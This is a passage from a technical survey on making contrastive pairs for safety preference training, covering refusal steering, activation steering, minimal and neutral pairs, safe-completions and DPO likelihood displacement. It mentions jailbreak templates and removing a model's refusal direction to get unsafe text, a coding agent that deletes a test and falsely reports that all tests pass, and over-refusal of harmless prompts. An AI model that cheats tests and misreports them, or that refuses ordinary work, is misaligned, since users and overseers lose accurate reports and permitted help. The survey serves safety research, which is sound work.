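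Versions written by two different models also differ in vocabulary, layout and length, so the target model may learn to recognise which model wrote the text instead of recognising the fault. *More is Less* (2025) is about the pitfalls of using multi-model pairs in safety training with DPO, and this is probably one of them.

### Steering the target model's own answers

The target model can also write the corrected version itself, if prompted to. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) did this with reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Training a model to reason better can weaken its earlier safety training, and copying safe answers from a larger model can then make its reasoning worse.

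For "refusal steering", Lee and colleagues place an instruction before each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The target writes its reasoning and its refusal, and a safety classifier discards any answer that is still unsafe. They then drop the instruction and use SFT to train the target on the remaining answers, along with its ordinary answers to harmless prompts. Unlike RLCD, this method uses only an encouraging prompt and no discouraging one, so the training data contains no misaligned versions.

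A short calculation shows why the target's own answers disturb it least. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the target before training, $\alpha$ the probability that it answers a given prompt safely, and $p^+_{\text{ref}}$ the distribution of its safe answers. For any other source of safe answers $r$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = -\log \alpha + D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p^+_{\text{ref}})$$

The left side measures how far the training answers are from what the target would normally write. The first term on the right is the same for every source. If one in ten of the target's answers is safe, this term is 2.3. The second term is zero only when the training answers follow the target's own distribution of safe answers. The refusal instruction shifts that distribution somewhat, so the method only approximates the ideal. A small distance also does not guarantee a good model.

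The results were still good. Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 38% to 10%, while its average on reasoning tests rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. Its refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from 0.8% to 2.8%. Another model's answers were not a safe substitute, even when the two models were about the same size. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points when it trained on answers that a DeepSeek model had written under the same instruction.

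Lee and colleagues also tried filtering without the instruction. On Qwen3-8B, the combined rate of harmful answers and needless refusals was 21.3% after training, compared with 4.5% with the instruction and 19.6% before training. That comparison exaggerates the instruction's value because they kept a prompt only if all five sampled answers were safe, so a prompt that the model handled safely half the time had a 1 in 32 chance of staying in the data. Keeping any safe answer would have been a fairer test.

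A developer could turn this into contrastive pairs by sampling the target again without the instruction and using its unsafe answers as the misaligned versions. Both versions would then be on-policy. This works only while the target still misbehaves on its own but can recognise the problem when told. Lee and colleagues tested single prompts, so it is unclear whether the method would work for long agent tasks.

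Activation steering acts on the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads and writes. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, used it to produce bad answers of four kinds: toxic, sycophantic, hallucinated, and unfaithful to a source document. For each kind, they recorded the model's activations on 128 pairs of violating and acceptable examples. In the simplest version, the steering vector $v$ is the average difference between the two sets. While the model writes, they add a multiple of this vector to its internal state $h$:

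$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$$

Stronger steering (a larger $\lambda$) generally made the fault more pronounced and the text less coherent. It also made the answers more alike in seven of eight combinations of model and fault, as measured by how well the whole set of answers compresses. An individual answer could still use varied vocabulary even when the set was repetitive.

Deshpande and colleagues then trained classifiers to detect each fault, using either steered answers or answers from prompts that asked for the fault. The best steering setting beat prompting for every fault except toxicity, but only 41 of the 136 settings tested across the four faults did so. The answers that showed the fault most strongly tended to produce worse detectors. They didn't train a target model on the steered answers, but repetition would probably hurt that training too, because the model would learn to avoid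 only a few stock forms of the fault. Steering also needs contrastive pairs to compute the vector, so it can only expand an existing collection.

### Generators that refuse or overact

A well-aligned generator may refuse to write the misaligned half. *HARC* (2026) needed harmful continuations to study, but its model refused to write any until the internal direction associated with refusal was removed. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used simpler methods, with five open models writing the answers. It got unsafe answers by applying jailbreak templates, which are prompts designed to get past safety training, or by sampling normally and using a classifier to pick out the failures. For harmless prompts, it used templates that caused refusals, so the rejected answers also covered over-refusal.

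A model that agrees to write the misaligned version may still write an unrealistic one. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that leading models portray villains less faithfully than good characters and struggle most with deceit, manipulation and selfishness, which are the traits a developer would want in many misaligned versions. The agent in the date-program example misleads the user with a sentence that is literally true. A model told to play a deceptive agent might instead have it gloat about fooling the user, and training against that would teach the target model to avoid something it never does.

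Asking for a small edit may avoid some of this overacting, since a model can change "11 of 12" to "all 12" without playing a villain. Impossible tasks can also avoid it, if the agent cheats. In the *MobileGrail* pipeline, agents rarely carried out the planned violation on their own, so another model drafts a plan that the agent may follow or ignore. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes using 74 open models to write risky examples and harmless lookalikes for a safety classifier. That should add variety, although models with similar safety training may share blind spots.

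In the table below, the percentages are GPT-4's agreement with the PopAlign labels, and the other entries are judgements based on the studies above.

| Route | Reliability of labels | Realism of the misaligned half | Similarity of the halves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed prompts | 76–92%, depending on the prompt | Often exaggerated, especially for deceit | Same request, different wording | Two answers per pair, no judge |
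| Inserted fault | Good if something checks that the fault is there | Good for small faults; long transcripts may contradict themselves | High, though length can differ | One edit; human review for agents |
| Stronger and weaker models | 84–88% for general quality, unknown for a specific fault | Real mistakes, but another model's | Low | Very low if the answers already exist |
| Target with and without a safety instruction | As good as the safety classifier | High, if the target still misbehaves | Same author, different content | Low |
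| Activation steering | Varies with strength and fault | Falls as steering gets stronger | Untested for pairs | Starter pairs and much tuning |
| Critique and revision | Depends on whether the revision removes the fault | High if the target wrote the draft | Usually high | One or more rounds of rewriting |

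## How close the two versions should be

The usual advice is to keep the two versions as similar as possible, ideally differing only in the behaviour being corrected (a minimal pair). This is because a model in preference training can lower its loss by learning any feature that separates the corrected versions from the misaligned ones, including length, tone and format.

In DPO, a pair affects the loss through the difference between the log-probabilities of its two halves. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so if the halves share their first $k$ tokens, those terms cancel:

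$$\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) = \sum_{t>k} \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}) - \sum_{t>k} \log \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})$$

In both halves of the date-program pair, the agent reads the files, tries to fix the bug and runs the tests. These shared steps cancel out of the loss. From the deletion onwards, every token counts, even those that match, because the model predicts them from different preceding text in each half. An irrelevant change near the start of an answer, such as a friendlier greeting, therefore stops any matching text after it from cancelling.

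### Counterfactual edits

Researchers tried minimal pairs on text classifiers before anyone used them to train chatbots. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) wanted a classifier to judge whether a film review was positive from its opinions rather than from clues such as the film's genre. They paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of about 2,500 reviews, keeping each one coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

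They then trained a small neural network on the original reviews, the edited ones, or both:

| Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The network trained on original reviews did little better than guessing on versions where only the verdict had changed, so it must have relied heavily on the parts of the review that stayed the same. Training on both versions fixed this, and genre no longer predicted the verdict.

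Workers often disagreed about which edit was smallest. When two of them edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by about 26% on average, ranging from 42% for the shortest reviews to 16% for the longest. A long agent transcript probably also has many acceptable corrected versions that stay close to the original.

Later results were less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that edited examples helped no more than a similar number of ordinary ones in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Training on the edited examples could also make a model less robust on deliberately difficult examples.

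*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation. Suppose a sentence describes two children eating pizza. An editor takes the true statement "the two children are eating something" and makes it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model that sees only edits like this can learn to check only the verb. It will then miss the error when someone changes "two" to "three".

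They proved a version of this for a simple linear model. The model learns to ignore irrelevant features if the edits change every feature that determines the label. If the edits change only some of the features that determine the label, the model treats the rest as no more reliable than the irrelevant ones. Under their assumptions, training on edits is worse than training without them when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the true signal.

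Their experiments on real sentences agree with this. A model trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79% on new insertions. On edits involving negation it scored 55%, compared with 69% for a model trained on ordinary data. For the same amount of data, a wider range of edits improved accuracy on a different dataset. The crowd workers' habits also created new shortcuts, because the edited data strengthened the link between negation words and contradiction.

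These were small classifiers, but the lesson probably applies to contrastive pairs. The two versions in each pair should differ as little as possible, and the collection as a whole should cover many kinds of difference. If every misaligned version in a dataset deletes a test, the target model may learn to avoid deleting tests but not the other ways of cheating that Zhong and colleagues found.

### Minimal revisions compared with other pairs

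The most direct test with a chatbot comes from D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They took 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and built four sets of pairs for training Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

- **Minimal revision**, which they call CLAIR: GPT-4-turbo improves the target's own answer.
- **Judged, own answers**: the target answers twice and GPT-4-turbo picks the better answer.
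- **Judged, others' answers**: both answers come from other models, with judgements already in UltraFeedback. About 80% of the preferred answers came from models weaker than the target.
- **Stronger model preferred**: GPT-4-turbo writes its own answer from scratch, and this is always preferred to the target's.

GPT-4-turbo was prompted to make each answer "clearer, more correct, and more engaging" and to copy everything that needed no correction. Filtering out badly formatted outputs and revisions that changed the length too much left about 29,000 revision pairs.

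They measured closeness in two ways. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both answers, divided by the number that appear in either. Levenshtein distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one answer into the other. They trained the target on each dataset with five methods, saved it after each of 18 passes through the data, and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The target originally scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version. The table gives the change in percentage points at the best of the 18 checkpoints:

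| Pairs | Jaccard similarity | Levenshtein distance | June test, DPO | June test, best method | August test, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal revision | 43% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Judged, own answers | 39% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| Judged, others' answers | 18% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +2.70 | +4.80 |
| Stronger model preferred | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 | +2.45 | +5.05 |

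The first and last rows give the most informative comparison. GPT-4-turbo wrote the better half of every pair in both datasets, but it edited the target model's answer in one and wrote a new answer in the other. On the June test, minimal revisions scored 3 to 9 points higher than new answers with all four methods that use both halves. With SFT, which uses only the better half, new answers did better, scoring +2.45 against +0.65. These results are what we would expect if the argument for minimal pairs is right, since a close match can help only if training compares the two halves.

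The case for minimal revisions over judged pairs is weaker. The gain of 7.65 points required APO-zero, a relative of DPO that raises the probability of the better answer in each pair and lowers that of the worse one. DPO only has to widen the gap between the two probabilities, so it can lower both, an effect called likelihood displacement. With DPO, minimal revisions gained almost nothing on the June test, while the target's own judged answers gained 4 points. On the August test, the best results for these two datasets differed by only 0.6 points.

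Judged pairs also did better on AlpacaEval, where a model judges open-ended answers, improving the score by up to 7.6 points compared with 5.1 for minimal revisions. About half of the 7.65-point gain came from trivia questions, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. All of these tests measure general helpfulness, not whether a model has stopped misbehaving.

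The revisions were not very minimal either. Even in the dataset with the closest pairs, the Jaccard similarity was below one half, only slightly above that of two answers from the same model. In one example, the target model had miscounted the Parisian restaurants in a table. GPT-4-turbo corrected the number, but it also reworded most of the answer and added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. It had been asked to make the answer more engaging, so this was reasonable. A developer who wants to correct a narrow fault could ask for that change alone, and would probably get much closer pairs.

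### Pairs that differ widely and still work

If irrelevant differences are so harmful, pairs made from the answers of two different models should be poor training data. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that such pairs can work well even when both models are weak. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, to prefer answers from a small Qwen model to answers from an even smaller one. The target averaged 57.2% on 11 benchmarks before training:

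| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (scores 45.8%) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (34.3%) | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (57.5%) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8%) | 63.4% |
| The original Tülu 3 data, from much stronger models | | 63.0% |

In the first row, the target improved by learning to prefer answers from a model 11 points worse than itself. In a separate experiment, using SFT to imitate the better answer in each of a set of weak pairs cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average from 63.9% to 56.1%, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5%. The difference between the two answers evidently contained useful information that the better answer alone did not.

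These were far from minimal pairs. The embeddings of the two answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.12, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The original Tülu 3 pairs were no closer. The size of the quality gap mattered more than similarity. When Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, performance generally rose as the gap grew to about half a point on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings of very strong models with small gaps made the target model worse.

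Their analysis of a much simpler learner suggests why irrelevant differences need not ruin the training. The student is a linear classifier that learns to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match the correct classifier, with 1 for a perfect match. Training can improve the student if

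$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0, e_\Delta \rangle > 0$$

The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers. In the second, $e_0$ is the student's own error and $e_\Delta$ is the difference between the teachers' errors. Irrelevant differences between the teachers therefore do harm when they line up with the student's existing errors. With thousands of dimensions, two unrelated errors rarely line up. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such teacher pairs will improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

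This may explain why the two sets of experiments disagree. Both Qwen models are from the same family and presumably write in a similar style, which means that many of the differences between their answers vary from pair to pair and average out. When GPT-4-turbo's answers are always preferred to the target's, every pair contains the same differences in style, and training pushes the target away from its own style. Neither study tests this explanation directly, but it suggests that developers should worry most about irrelevant differences that recur in the same direction across the dataset.

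Such a difference can make the target less safe, because the stronger model's answer is not always the safer one. Training on the 3B and 1.5B Qwen answers lowered the target's average score for resisting jailbreaks from 90.1% to 74.7%. Geng and colleagues suspect that this happened because the 3B model, though better at most tasks, is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model. That can't fully explain the drop, because training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1%.

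### Overshooting the corrected version

Another of their experiments shows that a target model can go far beyond the better half of a pair. Geng and colleagues wrote answers with different numbers of bold headings and used them to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which normally wrote 5.9 per answer:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
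| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

In the second experiment, no preferred answer had more than three headings, yet the model learned to turn almost every word into a heading. A preference pair shows the model which way to change but not how far. Imitation can also overshoot, but by much less. Training the model to copy answers with nine headings raised the average to 24.6.

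In SFT, the corrected version is a target for the model to match, but preference training can push the model past it. Suppose the corrected report in every pair mentions one more problem than the misaligned report. The developer wants the agent to disclose problems such as a deleted test, but the agent may learn to list every warning and every command it ran, until the user can't find the important part. Minimal pairs don't prevent this. They isolate the difference between the two versions, which could make overshooting easier if that difference always goes in the same direction.

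A developer can counter this by adding pairs whose rejected version errs in the opposite direction. For example, the preferred version in two pairs could be "11 of 12 tests pass", with the rejected version being the false "All tests pass" in one and a three-page report that buries the failure in the other. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model should help too, but it would also slow the intended change.

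The heading experiment is an extreme case, because the trait is easy to increase and every pair rewards it. Its last row is encouraging, though, because the number of headings barely changed when both halves had three. An irrelevant feature therefore had little effect when it was equal across the pair.

### Neutral pairs

Developers can also use neutral pairs to teach a model directly that some differences don't matter. A neutral pair contains two answers that differ only in irrelevant features, such as a terse and a chatty version of the same honest report, and is labelled as a tie. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes CROME, a method that trains a reward model on both neutral and minimal pairs.

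They first had Gemini 2.0 Flash list the qualities that should determine the score for a given question, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrote an existing answer to make one of those qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. These are close to minimal pairs, and the reward model trains on them with the usual loss. For a neutral pair with scores that differ by $\Delta$, the loss is

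$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The loss on a neutral pair is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart. It equals the ordinary preference loss averaged over both possible orders, so a developer whose software has no label for ties can include each neutral pair twice, with the preferred answer swapped.

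The difficulty is in making two answers that are truly equal in quality. Srivastava and colleagues tried three ways:

- **Paraphrase.** A model rewords an answer. The rewording can accidentally change its quality.
- **Matched content.** A model rewrites the worse answer of a pair until its content is as good as the better one's, while keeping its style.
- **Unrelated question.** Software attaches both answers to a question that neither of them addresses. Both are now useless, so any difference in score must come from something superficial.

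The third way needs no rewriting and no list of irrelevant features, but it suits accuracy and relevance better than harm. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous even under a question about gardening, and a tie label would train the reward model to rate them no worse than a refusal. Matched content therefore seems better for safety data.

With Gemma-2-9B as the base, the full method scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model ranks answers correctly, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training. On the safety questions, it scored 87.1%, compared with 77.5%. It was also more accurate than an earlier data-augmentation method on 21 of 23 tests that reworded answers or added irrelevant text. When the researchers used the trained reward model to choose among another model's answers, fewer jailbreaks succeeded and the refusal rate on harmless prompts stayed about the same.

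All the versions trained with neutral pairs did better than a version trained on the minimal pairs alone. This makes sense if rewriting an answer to change one quality always changes others too. For example, a model that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, and the neutral pairs teach the reward model to ignore the length. For the date program, a developer could pair a two-line honest report with a ten-line honest one, and a curt false report with a polite false one, and label both pairs as ties.

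### The closest acceptable answer to a harmful request

Developers have often treated a refusal as the obvious correction to a detailed harmful answer, but the two have almost nothing in common. Suppose someone asks which methods car thieves use, and the misaligned version gives instructions for stealing a particular model of car. A flat refusal removes everything harmless along with the instructions. An answer that describes well-known methods in general terms, and perhaps explains how owners can protect themselves, leaves out only the part that would help a thief.

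OpenAI moved towards answers of the second kind with GPT-5 in 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that refusal training had taught models to judge the user's intent from the prompt. This made their responses depend too much on wording. An earlier model, o3, gave full technical details for setting off a pyrotechnic charge when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when asked for the same information more bluntly.

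The new method judges the answer. SFT first teaches the model three kinds of response: a direct answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with a reason and a safe alternative. Reinforcement learning then multiplies two scores, each between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here $h$ measures how helpful the answer is and $s$ how well it follows the safety policy. A fully dangerous answer has $s = 0$ and scores 0, however useful it is. A flat refusal might have $s = 1$ and $h = 0.1$, which scores 0.1, while a safe partial answer with $h = 0.6$ scores 0.6. The method doesn't use contrastive pairs, but it ranks possible corrections in the order a developer making pairs would need.

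To isolate the effect, OpenAI trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, its answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers judged 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusing model's. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusing model's more helpful in 30%.

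The safe-completion model did worse in one area, breaking the policy slightly more often on malicious requests for help with illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor, because the model's answers tended to be less harmful when it broke the policy. Similarly, in a test on dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the change in safety training may explain only part of that gap.

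A partial answer is a better correction for many requests, but it is harder to get right because the reviser may remove too little. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measures, among answers that offer an alternative, the share whose alternative is itself unsafe. Applying the same check to corrected versions before training could help a developer catch this problem.

Refusals also tend to begin with the same few words, which gives the target an easy shortcut. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I cannot...") from the explanation that follows it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary instructions plus 256 safety examples, in versions with and without the stock sentence. The table gives the share of prompts that each model answered, averaged over two test sets of each kind:

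| Safety examples contain | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and explanation | 2% | 40% |
| Explanation only | 4% | 66% |
| Explanation only, naming the requested act | 5% | 76% |

When the training data included the stock sentence, the model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Without that sentence, it explained how and still declined to help blow up a house. This was SFT, so the training data contained no misaligned versions. The shortcut could be even stronger in preference training, because the stock sentence would distinguish the two versions in nearly every pair. The explanation that names the act depends on the request, so the model has to take into account what the user is asking for.

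People react better to partial answers too. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate 3,840 responses, and found that partial compliance reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But they defined partial compliance as a deliberately vague answer that seems cooperative and doesn't say that anything is missing. Such a response may be the closest text to a full answer, yet it misleads the user in much the same way as "All tests pass" does. In the example that Yuan and colleagues give, GPT-5 openly declines to provide the details and then helps with the rest. This makes the two versions a little less close, but a developer trying to teach honesty should accept that.

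Zheng and colleagues also found that the nine models they examined rarely gave partial answers and that six reward models undervalued them. Such a reward model, if used to decide which half of a pair is better, may mark the partial answer as worse. It is safer to set the label when creating the pair and then check separately that the partial answer is safe.

Sometimes a refusal is the closest acceptable answer. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should decline if the user says they want to blow up a building, even if the information requested would otherwise be allowed. When a request deserves a partial answer, a model that always learns to prefer less detail may end up refusing instead. To reduce this risk, the developer can use the same partial answer in two pairs, preferring it to the dangerous instructions in one and to a refusal in the other.

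## Training the model to prefer the corrected version

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, which may be why DPO gained so little from the closest pairs in the experiments by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual reinforcement learning objective, which maximises a reward while penalising drift from a reference model. For any reward $r$, the model that does best on this objective is

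$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

This is the reference model with high-reward answers made more probable. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. But the formula can be turned around to express the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

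A reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the target model in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ is the corrected answer and $y^-$ is the misaligned one. The target model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Each $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ term is an implicit reward, $\hat r$, and the margin is the corrected answer's reward minus the misaligned answer's. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the frozen copy before the loss levels off.

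Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which the parameters must move to make each answer more likely. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(\hat r^- - \hat r^+)\,\big[g^+ - g^-\big]$$

Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so the part in brackets pushes the probability of the corrected answer up and that of the misaligned answer down. The factor in front sets the strength of this push. It starts at 0.5, approaches 1 if the model comes to favour the misaligned answer, and shrinks towards 0 as the margin in favour of the corrected answer grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause the model to produce degenerate text.

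### A lower loss and a less likely correction

Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that, before training, the honest report on the date program has a log-probability of −40 and the false one −41. Training moves them to −42 and −60. The implicit rewards are then

$$\hat r^+ = 0.1 \times (-42 + 40) = -0.2, \qquad \hat r^- = 0.1 \times (-60 + 41) = -1.9$$

The margin is 1.7, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.168, even though the honest report is now about seven times less likely than before ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). The loss would also be 0.168 if the honest report's log-probability had risen to −30 and the false one's had fallen to −48.

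This is called likelihood displacement. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and the pair contains no information about which ones. The displacement is benign if the agent now writes the honest report in different words. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it catastrophic when the probability moves to something harmful, as it would if the agent left the test in place but rewrote the program to recognise the tested date.

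### Why similar answers fall together

The gradient formula pushes the corrected answer up, so it may seem odd that its probability can fall. The reason is that both answers depend on the same parameters. After one small training step, the changes in the two log-probabilities are proportional to

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^+) \propto \|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^- \rangle, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^-) \propto \langle g^+, g^- \rangle - \|g^-\|^2$$

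If the answers have little in common, the inner product $\langle g^+, g^- \rangle$ is near zero, and the corrected answer rises while the misaligned one falls. If they are similar, the inner product is large, and pushing the misaligned answer down lowers the corrected one too. For example, if $\|g^+\|^2$ is 4, $\|g^-\|^2$ is 16 and the inner product is 6, the corrected answer falls by 2 units and the misaligned one by 10, so the margin still grows by 8. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls this coupling "gradient entanglement".

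The corrected answer can become less likely in this way only if the misaligned answer has the larger gradient. A 2024 analysis by Pal and colleagues helps explain why this is common when the two answers differ by a single token. Suppose the model gives a later token, shared by both answers, a probability of 0.95 after the corrected text and 0.85 after the misaligned text. The push on a token is proportional to one minus its probability, so the corrected answer pushes this token up in proportion to 0.05 and the misaligned answer pushes it down in proportion to 0.15. If the model represents the two contexts almost identically, the pushes combine and the token becomes less likely in both answers. A model that has already had SFT on good answers is usually more confident after the corrected text, so the downward push tends to be larger.

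*TAB-PO* (2026) explains that the shared tokens before the first difference cancel out, so DPO also does nothing to make them more likely, even if the model gives them low probability. Changes aimed at later tokens can still disturb them.

Displacement doesn't require long answers, however. Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, asking whether they agreed with a statement, with one-word answers:

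| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of the preferred word | Some of the words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes, and "Yes" after a space |

These are the largest drops during training, averaged over ten prompts. In the last row, the two words have opposite meanings and the probability went to other ways of saying yes. In the other rows, the words mean nearly the same thing, and some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

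A simplified model shows how this can happen. Each word has a position on a single scale, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at +1, and its score is that position multiplied by an internal number $h$. Training the model to favour No over Never raises $h$. When $h$ rises by 1, the score of Never falls by 2 and that of No by 1, but the score of Yes rises by 1. In a real model, each word has a long vector instead of a single position, and the words that gain most are those whose vectors point in the same direction as the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's.

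### Finding the risky pairs

Razin and colleagues turned this analysis into a score that developers can compute before training. As a model reads an answer, it computes a vector, called a hidden embedding, from which it predicts each token. Let $H^+$ be the sum of these vectors over the corrected answer and $H^-$ the sum over the misaligned one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score is

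$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

The score's formula resembles the expression for the change in the corrected answer's log-probability, but with hidden embeddings in place of gradients and the sign reversed. A high score therefore predicts a fall in that log-probability. The derivation relies on the simplifying assumption that training can change each embedding directly, so the score needed testing.

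They scored the pairs in two public preference datasets for three models, then trained each model on groups of 512 pairs with low, middling or high scores. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score exactly matched ranking them by how much probability the preferred answers lost. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred answers gained probability. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict this loss.

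The score depends on length because almost all the inner products between embeddings are positive, so a long misaligned answer raises the score by adding more terms. Razin and colleagues used a length-adjusted version to filter data.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues also trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solely to refuse harmful requests. Each model answered every prompt twice, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, the researchers marked it as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, they used a general reward model to choose the preferred one. They then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

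Training lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The models already refused most of the requests, so for over 70% of prompts both responses in the pair were refusals. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of the other, much as lowering the probability of "Never" also lowered that of "No", and the probability moved to answers that complied.

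Refusal rates dropped when Razin and colleagues trained the models only on pairs with two refusals, and also when they trained them only on pairs with two harmful, compliant answers. The rates did not drop when they used human-labelled answers from a variety of other models.

This experiment dates from 2024 and used small models, but *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for methods of this kind.

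### Filtering the pairs or changing the loss

Filtering removes the risky pairs without changing the loss function. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but when they kept more, refusal rates fell again. Discarding 85% of a dataset is expensive if people wrote it, but less so if a model did.

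The simplest change to the loss is to add an imitation term:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The imitation term rises whenever the corrected answer loses probability. In the worked example, the DPO loss falls by 0.525 and the imitation term adds $2\lambda$. The total still falls if $\lambda$ is 0.1 but rises if it is 0.3, so the term prevents the corrected answer from losing probability only if its weight is high enough. In the refusal experiment, adding an imitation term stopped refusals from dropping, but filtering raised them more.

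DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed, applies a penalty only when the corrected answer falls below its starting probability:

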